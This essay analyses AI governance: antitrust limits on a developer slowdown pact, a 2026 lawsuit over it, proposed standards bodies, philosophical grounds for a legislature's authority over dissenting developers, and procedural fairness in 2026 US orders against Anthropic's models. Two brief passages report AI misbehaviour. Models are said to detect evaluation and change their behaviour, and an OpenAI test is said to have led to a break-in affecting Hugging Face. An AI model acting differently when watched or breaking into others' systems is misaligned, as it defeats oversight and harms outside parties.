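Developers would take a further risk by pressuring a company outside the pact. Rosenbacke and colleagues want cloud providers to require outside supervision from the laboratories they serve. A cloud provider could adopt that policy by itself. If the leading developers organised the policy to cut off a rival, they would look more like the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell dresses to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild inspected shops, held hearings and fined members that broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned it as "an extra-governmental agency" and did not accept that the copying justified the boycott.

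A law requiring the pause would remove most of these problems, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Antitrust law and the coal cases therefore both suggest that developers may argue for a rule together, but that a public body should impose it.

### The lawsuit over pacing

Six days after Amodei published his essay in September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want to represent other paying customers and are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs think a slowdown would make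 their subscriptions less valuable.

Without leaked emails or secret witnesses, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had replied that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver, which they cite as evidence that the companies intended to go ahead anyway. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

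This seems to be weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which doesn't by itself limit what OpenAI produces, and Musk promised nothing for his own company. A chief executive can say that a rival is right without agreeing to do what the rival suggests. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were talking privately, although he described the subject as safety. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, what the companies said in those talks will probably matter more than anything the executives posted.

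Another case in the same federal district suggests what a judge might look for. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that on November 14 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss a claim that three memory chip makers had conspired to restrict supply. The companies said they had merely watched one another "like hawks", but Wise replied that the allegations described "hawks flying in formation". Those plaintiffs could point to simultaneous production cuts and prices that had risen 171.8% in a year. The AI subscribers will have a harder time if they can't identify a model that arrived late, or got worse, because of an agreement.

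The subscribers object to the companies deciding together. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they accept that a company may slow down alone, or ask Congress and the White House for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their view that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The subscribers are customers rather than an unwilling developer, but their argument is close to Sutherland's, since they object to interested parties making a decision that affects everyone else.

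By early December, no judge was known to have ruled on whether the companies had made an agreement. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the subscribers opposed this in late October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge refused in November to let the company separate itself.

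### The request for an exemption

Amodei's waiver would have covered certain conversations about safety, but the industry later seems to have asked for more. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters to companies outside the group because an exemption for conversations would let developers compare test results, while an exemption for a slowdown would let them decide together when to release new products.

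The administration's response was mostly discouraging. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and added that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump had just dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

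The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law allowed companies to cooperate on safety, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department was considering new guidance and that companies could already ask it to review a proposed arrangement. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

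Woodward and Lehane are probably right about safety research. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a warning about a dangerous model is much the same kind of information. But that statement did not cover agreements about output or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing laws, including one written for joint research. The companies therefore don't need an antitrust exemption for much of Amodei's first step, but agreeing to a common limit on the pace of development without one would still be legally risky.

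Congress had considered the question before Amodei raised it. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the subscribers who sued in September said that Congress had enacted no exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, contributors were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

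Even a broad exemption would protect only the developers that took part. It would stop customers from suing them for slowing down together, but it would not give them authority over a company that refused to join. That would take a law that created a rule-making body and required every frontier developer to follow its rules.

### Who would run Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something like this in July 2026. His standards body, modelled on FINRA, would test frontier models before release. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that testing would start as voluntary and later become mandatory, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Start-up and university models below the frontier would be exempt.

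The body would write the rules. It would also design the tests, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel Ödüllü Google DeepMind CEO'sundan yapay zekanın denetlenmesi için çağrı*. The industry would fund it. Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'* reports that the body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry funding need not disqualify the body, since FINRA's members fund it too. The division of board seats matters more, because the largest companies could hold a majority even on a board that includes independent experts.

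The body would also decide whom its rules cover. Hassabis wants it to choose the benchmarks that make a model "Frontier-class" and to update them as AI improves. Updates are needed because any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. But choosing the benchmarks would give the body a power that FINRA doesn't have, since federal law determines which firms have to register as brokers. If established developers influenced the benchmarks, they could lower a threshold to cover a new competitor or raise it to exempt one of their own models. Congress could reduce this danger by defining the risks that justify regulation and requiring a federal agency to approve any change to the threshold.

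Axios describes the body as "federally overseen", which could describe either version of the horse-racing law. If the agency could only check that the body's tests were consistent with a statute, a dissenting developer would in practice be subject to whoever controlled the board. If the agency could rewrite the tests, the developer could take its case to officials who don't compete with it, though they would need enough expertise to understand it. Felstead notes that Anthropic itself acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Until an agency has its own experts and computing power, its approval may be a weak check on the body.

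While the tests were voluntary, a developer could refuse them and face only criticism. Once they became mandatory, a developer might need to pass them before it could sell its model in the United States. Keeping a frontier model off the market could ruin a small developer before it won an appeal, much as expulsion could ruin a broker. The Alpine ruling suggests that an agency should review such a decision before it takes effect. In an emergency, when delay might be dangerous, the agency could instead issue a short temporary order of its own and review the evidence while the order was in force.

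By contrast, Axios reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. His plan avoids having competitors judge one another, although the agency would still have to find people who understand the models. Hassabis's plan would probably get experts to work sooner, but its voluntary phase raises an antitrust problem. If the body coordinated a slowdown before Congress gave it any authority, its members would be competitors agreeing to delay their products, and the subscribers suing them would have a much stronger case.

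Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A standards body that answered to a capable agency would meet that part of his objection, because his competitors would no longer have the final say. He could still think its tests were useless and ask what entitles Congress to impose them on him.

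## What gives a legislature authority over a developer that objects

If Congress orders Aidan Gomez to run a test he thinks useless, whether it may force him to comply is a separate question from whether he would do anything wrong by skipping the test if nobody could catch him. Enoch makes this distinction in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. A state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands, and it has authority if its commands create duties. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, sees no contradiction in saying that a driver does nothing wrong by running a stop sign when the road is clearly safe, and that the state may punish her anyway.

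Authority is harder to establish. A developer should not release a model that it knows will kill people, even if no law forbids it. But if Congress has authority, the developer has a reason to run a safety test because the law requires it, whatever the developer thinks of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Obligation* calls such a duty "content-independent".

### The case for owing no obedience

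Philosophical anarchists deny that people have a general duty to obey the law, though most don't want to abolish the state. Robert Paul Wolff argued that anyone able to choose has a responsibility to decide for herself what is right. Authority is a right to be obeyed, so a person who accepts it lets someone else decide for her. Wolff thought only a direct democracy in which everyone approved every law could avoid this conflict between responsibility and authority. By his reasoning, engineers who think a 90-day wait is pointless would abandon their responsibility if they waited merely because Congress told them to.

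The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wolff's argument seems to rule out promises and contracts too, since they require people to do things they may no longer want to. A company that holds its customers to their contracts can hardly rely on this argument. Even A. John Simmons, the best-known philosophical anarchist after Wolff, called it a "failed attempt".

Simmons's own case is more modest and harder to answer. He accepts that people could have a duty to obey, but thinks nobody has shown that most people do. Consent could create the duty, but few people have consented. Simmons (2019), *Obligation, political*, describes the sceptical conclusion that all or most citizens have no political obligations, even in just states. Klosko, who defends political obligation, concedes that the dominant position in the field may well be that there are no such obligations in the traditional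 sense.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian, added that neither a person nor a group can give people benefits they didn't ask for and then demand payment. A dissenting developer can combine these points into a serious case. It never agreed to the rule, and receiving protection from the police and the army doesn't count as agreement, because it gets that protection whether it wants it or not. A million people who outvote the developer have no more right over it than one person has, unless something besides their number gives them that right. The developer may have a duty not to endanger other people, but it owes that duty to them, not to Congress, and it can judge for itself what the duty requires.

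### An equal say

Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government*, traced the majority's authority to an earlier agreement by everyone. He held that people are naturally free and can join a political community only by consenting. He argued that the community must then act as one body, which can move in only one direction, so it must go where the greater force, the majority, carries it. He thought unanimity was nearly impossible, because illness and business keep people away from assemblies and those who attend have conflicting opinions and interests. He also argued that agreeing to join would mean nothing if each member stayed free to reject any decision.

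This may bind a community's founders, but it is less clear why it should bind people born centuries later. The comparison with a moving body also explains why majorities tend to get their way, but not why they are entitled to.

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, justifies a legislature's authority without relying on the original agreement. He imagines a citizen who rejects a law on its merits and asks why these few hundred legislators should decide for her. He answers that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. She then asks why the legislators who agreed with her didn't get more weight. He replies that majority voting favors neither side in advance and gives each opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions are to count equally.

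Waldron cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, when people choose between two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result (counting a tie as a result), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter who changes sides break a tie. Waldron argues that a law has authority because people sometimes need a common rule, disagree in good faith about what it should be, and have equal claims to decide. A fair majority vote respects those claims, so its result binds the people who lost.

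Estlund objects that a coin flip would be equally fair to everyone, yet nobody wants to make laws that way. Waldron replies that voting gives each person a better chance of deciding the result. Suppose three people vote, and each is equally likely to favor either side. A voter decides the result whenever the other two split, which happens half the time. If they drew one ballot at random, each would decide it only a third of the time. Estlund accepts the arithmetic but doubts that fairness explains why being decisive matters. Maximizing each member's chance of being decisive would also favor tiny assemblies, where that chance is higher. Part of the appeal of voting must be that legislators can change their minds after hearing evidence about a safety test, whereas the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on evidence.

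Estlund's deeper objection is that Waldron seems to believe both that a law has authority only if its basis is beyond reasonable objection and that people can reasonably disagree about everything in politics. Someone could then reasonably reject majority rule too, and no law would have any authority. Estlund avoids this result by denying that every sane and sincere objection amounts to a veto. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, makes the related argument that majority rule isn't neutral, because it is itself one contested idea of what equal respect requires. He adds that the 535 members of Congress are not the people, and that voters can choose them for selfish reasons without having to explain themselves.

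Thomas Christiano's argument survives these objections better because he doesn't claim that democracy is neutral. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) presents his view that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about how to do this, and their limited understanding affects their judgment, so they need a procedure that they can all see treats them as equals. Christiano thinks only democracy provides one. In his *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that the same principle also supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, so an assembly can't appeal to equality to justify taking those away.

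Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that a person should obey a law when everyone had an equal say in making it, because disobeying it would fail to respect their equality. A developer that skips a required test because it trusts its own estimate of the danger gives that estimate more weight than everyone else's. The argument applies to both free riders and sincere dissenters, since it doesn't depend on what the developer gains from the rule.

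Waldron accepts that some matters are unsuitable for a vote. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on whom to throw overboard, though they could vote on whether to draw straws. Similarly, a legislature may vote on a testing rule for all frontier developers, but a vote alone wouldn't justify ruining one unpopular company.

### Benefiting from other people's restraint

The principle of fair play explains what is wrong with free riding. In H. L. A. Hart's 1955 version, people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons 1979) compares this with John Rawls's version, which requires the scheme to be just and mutually beneficial and applies only to people who have accepted its benefits. If an AI safety rule is just and mutually beneficial, a developer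 that accepts the benefits of its rivals' caution owes them the same caution.

Nozick tried to refute the principle with an example. Your neighbors, 364 other adults, set up a public-address system, and each spends a day playing records, reading news and telling stories. After 138 days it is your turn. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, but you would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day. Nozick thinks you owe the neighbors nothing. He adds that, at the very least, a person should gain more from a scheme than she gives up by doing her share.

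The earlier example of four developers can show who meets this condition. Going fast earns a developer 3 but lowers every developer's payoff, including its own, by *c*. Three careful developers therefore spare the fourth a loss of 3*c*, and the fourth would give up 3 − *c* by being careful too.

| Fourth developer's estimate of *c* | Benefit from the others' caution | Cost of joining them |
|---|---|---|
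| 1.25 (free rider) | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 (dissenter) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The free rider gains more than it would lose by doing its share, so Nozick's condition doesn't excuse it. The dissenter also benefits but judges that the burden outweighs the benefit, like the neighbor who would rather have no broadcasts.

Simmons defends fair play by distinguishing people who accept benefits from people who merely receive them. His character Jones refuses to help pay for a neighborhood well, then takes water from it at night. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he owes a share because he went out of his way to use it. The free-riding developer looks like Jones if it plans its releases around its rivals' restraint. But safety is harder to accept or refuse than well water. A developer can't avoid benefiting when its competitors make the world safer, so receiving that benefit may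 not oblige it to do anything.

Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, replies that some benefits are too important for acceptance to matter. Nobody can have a decent life without the rule of law, defence, or protection from deadly diseases, so a state may presume that almost everyone gains from them. Public radio is different because a listener may sincerely think it is worth less than the $10 a month his station asks for, and he could manage without it.

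Protection from an AI catastrophe is like defence if a catastrophe is likely, and more like public radio if it is very unlikely. Klosko's distinction therefore can't persuade a dissenter until the two sides settle how great the danger is. He points out that people's interests bias their judgment of what they owe, and that this can happen on both sides of a dispute. He would settle disagreements about benefits and burdens democratically. So when the fair-play argument is used against a dissenter, it depends on the argument for an equal say.

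Klosko also considers people who accept that they have an obligation but want to choose how to meet it. In one example, Alicia has to do two years of military service but would prefer to make documentaries about the army. A developer might similarly offer to fund safety research instead of waiting 90 days before a release. Klosko objects that nobody can easily tell whether such contributions are equal, and that if everyone chose their own, the country might have no defence. A research grant would also not relieve the pressure that the developer's early release puts on its rivals.

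### Danger to other people

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others. He included "a definite risk of damage" as well as damage itself. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. A developer's liberty does not include exposing other people to grave risk without their consent.
2. Training or releasing some models without certain safeguards exposes people to such a risk.
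3. A government may stop people from doing what their liberty does not include, if stopping them doesn't do more harm than good.

The government may therefore enforce those safeguards whether or not the developer accepts them. Outsiders can bear the risk of a company's decisions. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in of July 2026.

Libertarians have particular trouble rejecting this argument, because it starts from the same liberty they defend. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), even Nozick allowed people to prohibit some risky activities, although he thought they should sometimes compensate those whom the ban disadvantaged. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek has argued that people can have a complaint about a risk even if no accident happens, which a developer might deny. He compares risks to hidden traps, which take away a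 safe path even if nobody steps in them.

The argument could easily rule out too much, since almost everything people do puts someone at risk. If everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they also share the benefits of driving. AI developers can make a similar argument, because many of the people they put at risk also use AI. But they would have to show that those people also benefit from leaving out the safeguard, and much of the gain from an early release may go to shareholders.

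The main difficulty is that developers disagree about the second premise, even if they all accept Mill's principle. Suppose a 90-day wait costs a developer and its customers $2 billion and halves the chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage to other people. The wait is worth its cost if the chance of an accident without it is above 0.8%. A developer that puts that chance at 5% expects the wait to prevent $12.5 billion of damage on average, so it can conclude that the wait is justified. A dissenter that puts the chance at 0.1% expects the wait to prevent only $250 million, so it can conclude that the wait is not justified.

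Cheaper rules are easier to justify to both of them. A test that costs $20 million and prevents one accident in ten is worth its cost if the chance of an accident is above 0.04%. Even the dissenter puts the chance higher than that, so it should accept the test unless it also doubts that the test works.

The three premises also don't explain why a legislature should be the one to act. If a danger is obvious and immediate, a court or even a bystander might be entitled to stop it. A legislature is useful when people have to agree on a threshold. Everyone has a duty to drive safely, but drivers still need a common speed limit. Similarly, a developer needs to know how much testing is enough.

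### Refusals that have no effect

Consent doesn't always create a duty to obey, for example when it is given under duress. Estlund (2017) argues in *Normative Consent and Authority* that a refusal to accept someone's authority can also have no effect, if it is wrong to refuse. A person who wrongly refuses then has the same duties as if she had agreed. She has them even if nobody asked for her consent, because refusing wouldn't have released her from them.

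*Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (Maring 2022) describes a group facing a danger too big for any one member to handle, as in films about a zombie apocalypse. Someone takes charge and gives the right orders. The others ought to do what she tells them, but Maring doubts that this makes her an authority. They may just have a duty to do the right thing, which happens to be what she ordered. In that case, the claim that they should have consented to her orders doesn't help explain why they ought to follow them.

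Estlund calls this kind of criticism the "bypass objection". He replies that the danger explains why refusing would be wrong, which in turn explains why the leader has authority. Similarly, if a spark causes a fire that causes smoke, the fire is still part of the explanation for the smoke. His reply answers the claim that consent can't be part of the explanation, but doesn't prove that it is. Edmundson (2011) doubts that consent theories, including Estlund's, have enough of the virtues of ordinary consent to justify political obligation.

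Estlund's theory of normative consent concerns what anyone in a given situation ought to agree to, which may differ from what a particular person wants. By contrast, when doctors ask what a patient in a coma would have agreed to, they look at her actual beliefs and desires. A government that relied on normative consent therefore couldn't tell a dissenting developer that a rule expressed the developer's true will.

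A free rider is clearly wrong to refuse a rule if its only reason is to exploit its competitors. A conditional cooperator may be right to refuse while its rivals are free to race, but it loses that excuse once the rule covers them. A dissenter that sincerely thinks a rule useless isn't obviously wrong to reject it. But rejecting every fair procedure for settling the disagreement would be harder to justify, because other people would then have to live with the dissenter's estimate of the danger.

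### When the rule-maker judges better

*Authority, Equality and Democracy* (Marmor 2005) treats democratic authority as part of a wider puzzle about why someone should have a reason to do something because another person tells her to. Joseph Raz answered in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority serves the people under it. They already have reasons to act, including moral ones, and a rule normally has authority over them if they would act on those reasons better by following the rule than by deciding for themselves.

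Raz also thought that an authoritative rule replaces some of the considerations a person would otherwise weigh. Suppose an agency judges correctly whether a model is safe to release in 90 cases out of 100, and the developer does so in 70. If the developer obeys only when it agrees with the agency, it will still be right in only 70 cases. It benefits from the agency's better judgment only if it sometimes obeys when it disagrees.

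A developer that objects can answer that it knows more about its models than any official does. If so, Raz's argument gives the official no authority over the developer on that subject. Raz accepted this consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that anyone has a general duty to obey the law, and thought a law could have authority over some people and not others. A testing rule might therefore bind a start-up with no safety staff but not a leading laboratory, which is awkward for a legislature that wants one rule for everyone.

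A leading laboratory may still overestimate its own judgment. An agency that sees every developer's results could recognize a pattern where each developer has seen only one instance, and it doesn't stand to lose billions of dollars if a release is late. Some decisions also require coordination. A conditional cooperator may know exactly how careful it should be and still need a law that holds its competitors to the same standard. But no agency yet has both the authority and the expertise this requires, so the claim that a regulator would judge better is still weak against the best-informed developers.

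### How the arguments apply to each kind of developer

The table assumes that the rule covers the developer's rivals and that a fairly elected legislature adopted it.

| Argument | Conditional cooperator | Free rider | Dissenter | Reneger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Fair play | Applies | Applies if it accepts the benefits, or if they are indispensable | Fails by its own estimate | Applies if it still benefits from others' restraint |
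| Danger to others | Applies if the risk is grave | Applies if the risk is grave | Depends on the risk it disputes | Applies if the risk is still grave |
| Normative consent | Applies, since it has lost its excuse | Applies | Applies only if its refusal is wrong | Applies if withdrawing is wrong |
| Better judgment | Applies, mainly through coordination | Applies if its reasons include duties to others | Applies only if the rule-maker judges better | Depends on why it changed its mind |

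A reneger may now be a dissenter or a free rider, so most of the entries in its column depend on why it changed its mind. The free rider has no good answer to the argument about danger, because it agrees that the risk is grave and wants everyone else to reduce it.

### Whether a company's consent matters

The arguments for requiring consent are about people. Locke begins with human beings who are free and equal by nature, and Wolff with a person's responsibility to decide for herself. A company has no such freedom or responsibility by nature. The law creates it, lets it own property and make contracts, and usually protects its shareholders from having to pay its debts, so it can hardly claim a natural freedom from that law.

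Rules for a company also restrict the people in it. Researchers may lose the chance to finish their work, and investors may lose their savings. They keep their claims to fair treatment when they act through a company, but those claims don't entitle them to veto the rules. A chemist who mixes explosives at home needs at least as much supervision as a company that does the same, and incorporating shouldn't give anyone more freedom to endanger the neighbors.

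The argument for an equal say applies to people, so it holds even though companies have no vote. An American engineer or shareholder had the same vote as any other citizen, and giving the company a vote too would count its owners' opinions twice. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to foreign owners and staff, because they had no vote.

Tacit consent works badly as a basis for authority over individuals, but it works better for companies. Locke thought that anyone who owned land in a country, lodged there for a week or even traveled on its roads had tacitly agreed to obey its laws. David Hume replied that this was like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep had agreed to obey the captain, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A company chooses where to incorporate and where to sell its products, and it can sometimes leave a market without giving up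 everything it has. But if doing business in a country meant accepting every law there, a company would have consented even to an outrageous one. A company's choice to operate in the United States can therefore help justify holding it to a reasonable rule, but whether the rule is reasonable has to be shown in some other way.

### When experts disagree about the danger

Experts disagree about how likely a model is to cause a disaster, and this weakens every argument that depends on the size of the risk. If they agreed that a disaster was likely, the argument from danger might be enough by itself. As it is, a developer that thinks the risk is small can deny that it gains from its rivals' caution, that it seriously endangers anyone, that its refusal is wrong, and that officials understand the danger better than it does. If its estimate is right, it may be correct on all four points.

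But disagreement doesn't make the developer's estimate the right one to use. Suppose two equally qualified groups of experts put the chance of an accident at 0.1% and 5%. Someone who gives them equal weight will estimate it at 2.55%, well above the 0.8% at which the 90-day wait becomes worthwhile. The developer will say its experts deserve more weight, but the more worried group will say the same of its own, and both may have interests that affect their judgment.

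The argument for an equal say is the most important one here because it doesn't require people to agree on an estimate of the risk. It requires only that they need a common decision and have a fair way to reach one. Some AI risks do call for a common decision. If a model might break into computer systems around the world, for example, people who fear it can't protect themselves by refusing to use it. Whether or not the legislature adopts a rule, everyone will live with someone's estimate. If it does nothing, that will be the developer's estimate, which they never consented to live with.

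This is also the best answer to the libertarian case. Libertarians usually think the absence of a rule needs no justification, because each person is then free to act as she likes. But they also agree that nobody is free to endanger others seriously. The experts dispute whether the developer is doing so, and leaving the release unregulated settles that dispute in the developer's favor.

The argument from danger still supports rules that are worthwhile even on low estimates of the danger, such as the $20 million test. More expensive rules need the authority of a fair vote, though a vote doesn't make them good policy. A developer that objects may be right about the danger, and it should remain free to publish its evidence and campaign for repeal.

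An anarchist could accept all this and say it shows only that the government may stop the developer, not that the developer has a duty to obey. For a rule that inspectors can easily check, permission to enforce it may be enough. A duty matters more when inspectors can't see what a company does inside its systems, because compliance then depends partly on whether the staff believe they ought to comply.

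## How the decision must be made

A fair vote can give a legislature the authority to require safety tests, but officials then have to decide which models need testing and whether a particular model has passed. A developer that opposed the requirement may still be right that an official has misread a result or singled out the wrong company, so it needs a fair way to make that case. The public needs fair procedures too, because officials can go easy on a developer that lobbies them.

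### Seven conditions

Governments have long restricted drug makers, banks and airlines, and the procedures that protect those companies from arbitrary treatment would suit AI developers too.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Authority in published law | Officials claim a power when they want one, and developers can't tell in advance what is forbidden |
| Notice and a hearing | Officials act on a mistake that the developer could have corrected |
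| Stated reasons | The developer doesn't know what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether the motive was safety |
| Evidence open to challenge | A faulty test decides the case |
| An impartial decider | A rival or a political opponent uses safety as a pretext |
| Appeal | One official's error stands |
| Equal treatment | Competitors with equally dangerous models profit from the restriction |

Rost connects several of these requirements to political theory. On this account, a decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can understand the reasons for it and could reasonably accept them. A dissenter doesn't have to be persuaded, but should be able to see why a reasonable official might have made the decision. Rost also uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in someone else's life. People escape domination when they have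 a practical way to challenge and overturn decisions that affect them. An official who could switch off any model without answering to anyone would therefore dominate developers even while leaving them alone.

Evidence is often the hardest condition to meet. Rost describes COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, with written warnings, even though its maker kept the method secret and the court couldn't verify it. Disclosure would mostly have solved that problem, since anyone with statistical training could have checked the program. Disclosure would do less for frontier AI, because recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behavior. A developer and a regulator could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model behaved normally. So the developer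 should be able to have a test repeated under different conditions, and the regulator should be free to distrust a result that looks too good.

Some evidence is dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting a model to attack a power grid. A regulator could show such evidence to the developer and to an independent expert with a security clearance, and publish the rest of its reasoning.

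An emergency may not leave time for all this. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The Court weighed how much the person stood to lose, how likely officials were to make a mistake that more procedure would prevent, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. It decided that the hearing could come afterward. By the same reasoning, an agency that suspended an AI model in an emergency would owe the developer a hearing within days, and the suspension should end automatically if nobody held one.

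### The US government and new models in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructed federal agencies without needing a vote in Congress. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would use that process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners.

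The order does not authorize a licensing requirement, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms against the government. As an analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, points out, the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing by order without a statute. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that officials had not yet published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. Officials could therefore classify a developer's model under a test the developer had never seen, though the developer could ignore the result as long as taking part was truly voluntary.

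The order that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users came only ten days later, and it was mandatory. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the order covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both for all its customers. The company thought there might have been a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's demand for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

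Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a June 30 letter that it no longer needed a license to export either model. The models returned on July 1.

The June 12 order had a basis in published law, though perhaps a weak one. Export-control law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Cato Institute (2026) cited research that raises significant doubts about whether those provisions were meant to cover AI models. No court settled the question before the department withdrew the order.

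The order did worse on most of the other conditions. It gave ninety minutes' notice, which is not enough time to prepare a reply. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. Lutnick signed both the letter imposing the restriction and the letter lifting it, and no independent official had to approve either. Much of this may have been legal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export decisions from the usual rules on public notice and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. Congress wrote those exemptions with weapons technology and foreign buyers in mind, and they are poorly suited to orders that take an American company's product off the American market.

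The government's best defense is that it faced an emergency. If officials believed that foreign hackers could use Fable 5 to break into important systems, waiting a week for a hearing could have been reckless. That would justify acting first and perhaps keeping some details secret, but not leaving the public without an official explanation after the restriction had ended.

Equal treatment is harder to assess. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that officials had vetted. The company did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm. The government had made a request of OpenAI but had given Anthropic an order. The models may have differed enough to justify the different treatment, but without a published standard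 nobody outside the government could check. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In August, five Democratic senators also pressed the administration about its opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner.

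Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about impartiality. It was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, and the EFF, a digital-rights group, argued in a court brief that the Pentagon's actions were meant to punish an uncooperative company. The Commerce Department is a different agency, so the Pentagon's motives don't prove anything about Lutnick's. But an agency can answer such a suspicion by publishing its reasons, and the Commerce Department had published none.

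Critics concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the export controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime", and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the framework voluntary "in name only". Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, because the executive order did not make it illegal to release a model without permission, as a license requirement would. But after June 12, a developer thinking of refusing a 30-day review knew that officials might respond by making it withdraw the model that same evening, so most companies would agree to the review.

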